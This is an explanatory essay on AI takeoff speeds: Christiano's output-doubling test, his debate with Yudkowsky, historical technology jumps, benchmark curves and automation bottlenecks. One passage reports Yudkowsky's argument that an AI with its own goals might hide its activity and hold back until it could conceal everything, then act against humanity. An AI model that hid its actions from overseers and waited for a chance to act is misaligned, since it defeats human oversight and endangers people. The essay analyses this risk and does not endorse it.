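Many writers call a gradual arrival a "slow takeoff" and a sudden one a "fast takeoff", which causes some confusion. AI Impacts cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In the more recent debate, "slow" often means a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate, and *davidson on takeoff speeds* points out that a "slow takeoff" can be fast.

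### A test for a gradual path

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more precise test in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). The path is gradual if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. World output now grows just under 3% a year, so it doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year.

The table shows two invented paths. On both, people's output starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year, and total output is the same in year 5. On the gradual path, AI's output starts at about 1 and triples every year, a growth rate taken from the LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast*. On the sudden path, AI adds nothing measurable until year 5.

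| Year | Output, gradual path | Growth that year | Output, sudden path | Growth that year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 101 | – | 100 | – |
| 1 | 107 | 6% | 103 | 3% |
| 2 | 119 | 11% | 106 | 3% |
| 3 | 147 | 24% | 109 | 3% |
| 4 | 225 | 53% | 113 | 3% |
| 5 | 454 | 102% | 454 | 303% |

The first path passes the test, because output more than doubles between years 0 and 4 and only then doubles within a year. The second path fails, because output grows by 13% in four years and then quadruples.

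A smooth trend can also fail the test if it is steep enough. Let $a$ be AI's output as a fraction of people's output, and let AI's output grow by a factor of $g$ each year. If people's output stays constant, the economy first doubles within a year when

$$\frac{1+ga}{1+a}=2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a=\frac{1}{g-2}$$

In a simple model where AI's output triples every year, the economy can't double in a year until AI produces as much as people do. By then, the economy has roughly doubled over the previous four years. If AI's output grows tenfold a year instead, the economy doubles in a year once AI produces an eighth as much as people do, and AI has added only about 12% to output over the previous four years. The dividing line between gradual and sudden in this model is therefore close to a tripling every year. OpenAI's revenue grew at about that pace in the year to August 2026, and Anthropic's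 grew much faster in 2025, but revenue is a poor measure of output.

A path that passes the test can still feel abrupt. If year 5 in the table were 2045, growth in 2041 would be 6%, a rate the world economy has occasionally reached without AI. People would have about three years between the first clearly abnormal growth and the year output doubled.

The test for a gradual path is also harder to pass if AI arrives early, even though date and speed are separate questions. World output isn't growing at anything like 19% a year, the rate that would double it in four years. A four-year doubling that began in January 2027 would end in January 2031, and if output first doubles within a year that starts before then, the path is sudden by this definition. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed this problem in an online debate, and Christiano accepted that his prediction would be wrong if AI transformed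 everything as early as 2025.

### The argument for a gradual path

Christiano's argument has three premises:

1. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so it usually comes first.
2. Many companies compete to build powerful AI, so somebody will build the worse version as soon as it pays.
3. The worse version is already very useful, so it has large effects of its own.

Suppose a company could raise the money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, another company could almost certainly have raised half as much to train an AI that would merely transform the world, and would have earned enormous profits in the meantime.

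The second premise also explains some apparent exceptions. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program that beat the best human Go players, was far stronger than earlier programs. In the debate, Christiano attributed such jumps to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the records. He expected fewer jumps once AI attracted hundreds of billions of dollars a year, because competitors would already have made the easy improvements. Nvidia's sales alone have now reached that level, so his condition seems to be met.

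He applies the same reasoning to AI research. AI will overtake people at research when it is about as fast as they are. If capability then takes about a year to double, the next two doublings might take six months and then three. For the doubling time to jump straight to ten seconds, AI would have to contribute almost nothing until it was millions of times faster than people.

### Yudkowsky's reply: effects can wait for a threshold

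Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, mostly accepts that worse versions come first, but he denies that they must have nearly as much effect as later ones. An hour before physicists in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, their reactor was almost good enough, but it was useless as a source of power. Nobody released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world.

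Yudkowsky gives several reasons why useful abilities might not show up in economic output. In many industries, getting a product approved takes longer than inventing it, so designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little. He thought governments might still be deciding whether to allow self-driving cars when a company used technology that could drive one safely to build an AI that ends the world. An AI with its own goals might also hold back. It would have good reason to wait if it could hide only 95% of what it was doing, but it could act at once if it could hide everything.

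His own forecast fails Christiano's test because he expects economic growth of about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, with no years of very fast growth in between. People couldn't see this coming from GDP figures, and he said he found it strange to focus on GDP at all.

Christiano's best reply is that evolution was selecting chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, and hardly at all for their ability to invent things, so a small change could make their descendants vastly better at technology. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the debate, compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but forgets to hire salespeople. When it hires some, sales leap from almost nothing to millions. AI companies are trying very hard to make their systems useful, so they are unlikely to miss such a simple improvement for long.

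Yudkowsky answers that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain produced a mind that could generalize from stone tools to nuclear power stations, and that an AI developer might find a similar change. This is a good reason not to rule out a sudden path, but it gives little idea of how likely one is, because evolution provides a single example and AI developers search for improvements very differently from the way evolution does.

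### Would self-improvement create a threshold?

Christiano expects AI to be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky objects that a small difference in a feedback loop can have enormous consequences. For example, the multiplication factor in a nuclear reactor is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. After 10,000 rounds, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its starting size, while one with a factor of 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold.

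The same arithmetic also partly supports Christiano. The total gain from an outside improvement rises well before the factor reaches 1. At 0.6, the estimated strength of the research feedback loop, the total is 2.5 times the original improvement. It would be 5 times at 0.8 and 10 times at 0.9. If the factor rises over several years, AI companies will see progress get much faster before the loop can sustain itself. They will get little warning only if a single advance takes the factor most of the way to 1, or if the factor rises within weeks.

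Progress so far has been slower than the jump Yudkowsky thinks is possible, from mediocre to great self-improvement in a month or even an hour. Coding assistants took about five years to go from almost useless to writing most of Anthropic's code, and METR could measure an acceleration while people still directed the research. But people inside the companies see the warning signs most clearly, because research could speed up severalfold while world output continued to grow at 3%.

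Forecasters who followed the debate leaned toward Christiano. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Metaculus users gave a 69% chance that his test would favor a gradual path, about four points lower than before the debate. Christiano himself put the chance of a sudden path at about one-third.

### How often has technology jumped?

Both men relied heavily on examples, which are easy to find for either side. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is more systematic. It measures a jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress in 5, so the jump is 95 years.

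They examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of which were at least a hundred years. Many of these trends were too short or noisy for anyone to be confident that the jump was real. Ten events produced a clear jump of more than a century:

- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt
- the *Great Eastern*, an enormous Victorian steamship
- the first and second working transatlantic telegraph cables
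- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece in the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987

About a third of the trends had at least one such jump. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to have them, so they treat that share as a loose upper bound for technology in general.

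The transatlantic flight is a good example of Yudkowsky's threshold. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the Wright brothers' first airplane could already fly at about the average speed of a record-breaking ocean liner, but it had no effect on transatlantic travel because it could fly only a few hundred feet. Airplanes gradually gained speed and range, and the first to cross the ocean nonstop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ship. Reliability could play the same role for AI that range did for airplanes. For years, an agent might work much faster than a person but replace nobody until it could get through a whole project.

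However, someone who had plotted the speed and range of airplanes could have predicted this jump, though not from the record for crossing the Atlantic. Grace makes the same point about missiles. So a sudden change in the economy needn't surprise people who measure the right abilities.

Some jumps also mattered less than they appear to. The first transatlantic telegraph cable sent short messages far faster than any ship, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words. A ship would have been quicker for a message of more than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed after about a month. Nuclear weapons released about 4,500 times as much energy per unit of weight as TNT, yet the researchers found no clear improvement in the cost of a given explosion. Trends in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, while other trends had 0.7. World output is far broader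 than any of these measures, so a jump in it is less likely.

The study found no jump of ten years or more in computer chess or image recognition, the two AI trends it covered. This is weaker evidence against sudden progress than it seems, because ten years is a very long time in AI. A system five years ahead of its rivals wouldn't count as a jump by this standard, but it could be extremely valuable.

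### Jumps and steady trends in recent AI

Benchmark scores can jump too. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reported that the best model scored 0.50% on its new set of unfamiliar games. Less than six months later, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reported a score of 62.7% under the standard rules. The much broader Epoch Capabilities Index showed no unusual jump over the same period. Epoch AI's September 2026 data insight found that the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

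One steady trend can produce both results. Suppose a model's underlying ability is $c$, a benchmark's difficulty is $d$, and $k$ measures how similar its tasks are in difficulty. The score is then roughly

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(c-d)}}$$

If $c$ rises steadily, the odds of success grow by the same factor each month, and the score follows an S-shaped curve, like the spread of a new technology. The score barely moves at first, because doubling a tiny score still gives a tiny score, but then it rises quickly.

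On ARC-AGI-3, the odds rose from about 0.005 to 1.7, a factor of more than 300. If they had grown at a steady rate, they would have doubled about every three weeks, and the score would have reached about 30% in late July. The actual score on July 24 was 30.16%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). The fit is close, but three scores from two companies are too few to rule out a real leap between them. At 14 points a year, the combined index would have gained six or seven points over the same period. Its benchmarks go through their steep phases at different times, so their jumps largely average out.

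*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* has a similar example. If an AI's effective IQ triples every year, going from 5 to 15 produces an obscure paper, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the growth rate is the same in both years.

This explanation doesn't settle the debate, because nobody knows how many points on the index correspond to a job, an industry or a percentage of world output. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky complained that people point to whichever trend turned out to be smooth, even though that trend doesn't predict when important abilities will appear. Christiano replied that he was happy to predict gradual change in revenue or jobs instead, and that critics with a better measure should name it.

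AI revenue has grown quickly, but it has not jumped from nothing to a large share of the economy. In the 2021 debate, Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, might start at less than $10 million a year and then double every year. That would be at most $320 million by 2026. Coding tools almost certainly earn many times that now, so he seems to have been right that early systems would be useful but much too cautious about how fast their revenue would grow.

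After the debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano found one clear disagreement, over whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the probability at 16% or higher, and Christiano's first estimate was below 4%. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because a faster trend than Christiano expected could explain the result without any threshold, and the result had no visible effect on the economy.

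### When the last human step goes

Steady gains in AI's ability can still cause an abrupt change in output if a single human step limits the whole process. For example, an insurer might pass every claim through ten steps, each staffed by ten people who can together handle 100 claims a day. If AI takes over one step each year and can handle 10,000 claims a day at each, the insurer will still complete only 100 claims a day until AI takes over the last step, when output can rise to 10,000.

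| Year | Steps people still do | Claims a day if staff can move to other steps | Claims a day if they can't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 8 | 125 | 100 |
| 4 | 6 | 167 | 100 |
| 6 | 4 | 250 | 100 |
| 8 | 2 | 500 | 100 |
| 9 | 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

AI improves equally steadily in both cases. If the staff can move, output triples between years 4 and 8, before it first doubles within a year, so an economy made up of such firms would pass Christiano's test. If they can't, output stays flat for nine years and then grows a hundredfold. Even when staff can move, output jumps tenfold at the end because the last tasks to be automated limit it until then, as in Amdahl's law.

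Christiano expects people to be making only modest improvements by the time they leave a process. That is plausible if AI can do part of the last step before it can do all of it. Suppose that in year 9 it can handle the simplest 80% of cases in that step. The staff could then keep up with 5,000 claims a day, and replacing them would only double output. If AI could handle 90% of the cases, the staff would no longer limit output at all. This works only if the simple cases are easy to identify. If a person has to check every case, because an AI's mistakes are hard to spot or because the law requires it, output would still jump when AI replaces the staff.

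Differences between sectors would make the change more gradual still. Suppose each sector triples its output in the year it automates its last human step. If sectors that make up 5% of the economy do so in a given year, they add ten percentage points to growth. If all sectors do so in the same year, the whole economy triples. A single general-purpose AI makes the second case more likely than it was for earlier technologies, because the same ability might replace both the last accountant and the last paralegal. Slow adoption would still spread the change out.

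Prices limit the effect on total output too. Suppose people spend half their money on things AI can produce and half on things it can't, and always buy them in the same proportions. If the first half becomes ten times cheaper, the same money buys 1.8 times as much. If it becomes ten thousand times cheaper, the money buys only about twice as much, because people still have to pay for the other half. In reality they would buy more of whatever became cheap, but having more of some things, such as tax returns, would add little value.

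If remote work accounts for a third of spending and becomes almost free, output grows by about half under the same assumption. So full automation of remote work could be very sudden for office workers without doubling world output in a year. Doubling output that fast would probably also require many robots, or new inventions valuable enough to change what people buy.

### Who expects what?

The forecasters in the table are predicting different events, so their dates aren't directly comparable. The last column summarizes how each expects the change to unfold. Most haven't answered Christiano's test.

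| Forecaster | Event and date | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project | Automated coder, with medians from about 2028 to 2030 | Sudden. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about a year |
| Kurzweil | AI that can do basically anything a human can by 2029, merger with machines by 2045 | Gradual, along a smooth exponential curve |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI, more likely than not by about 2036 | Fast, but with a period in which AI does most research and people still do some of the work |
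| Erdil | Full automation of remote work, around 2045 | Slow at first, then explosive economic growth |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI, with a median around 2076 | Gradual, with 10 to 20 years to build enough robots and people needed for the last few percent of many jobs |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | No date for full autonomy, and decades for AI's economic effects | Gradual, with people still specifying and controlling AI's work |

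Erdil expects full autonomy to come late and very fast growth to follow. His forecast could still count as gradual under Christiano's test, since AI would presumably be a very large industry by the early 2040s. If output doubled between 2041 and 2045 and then began to double every year, the path would pass the test, even though the world economy would be more than ten times as large in 2049 as in 2040.
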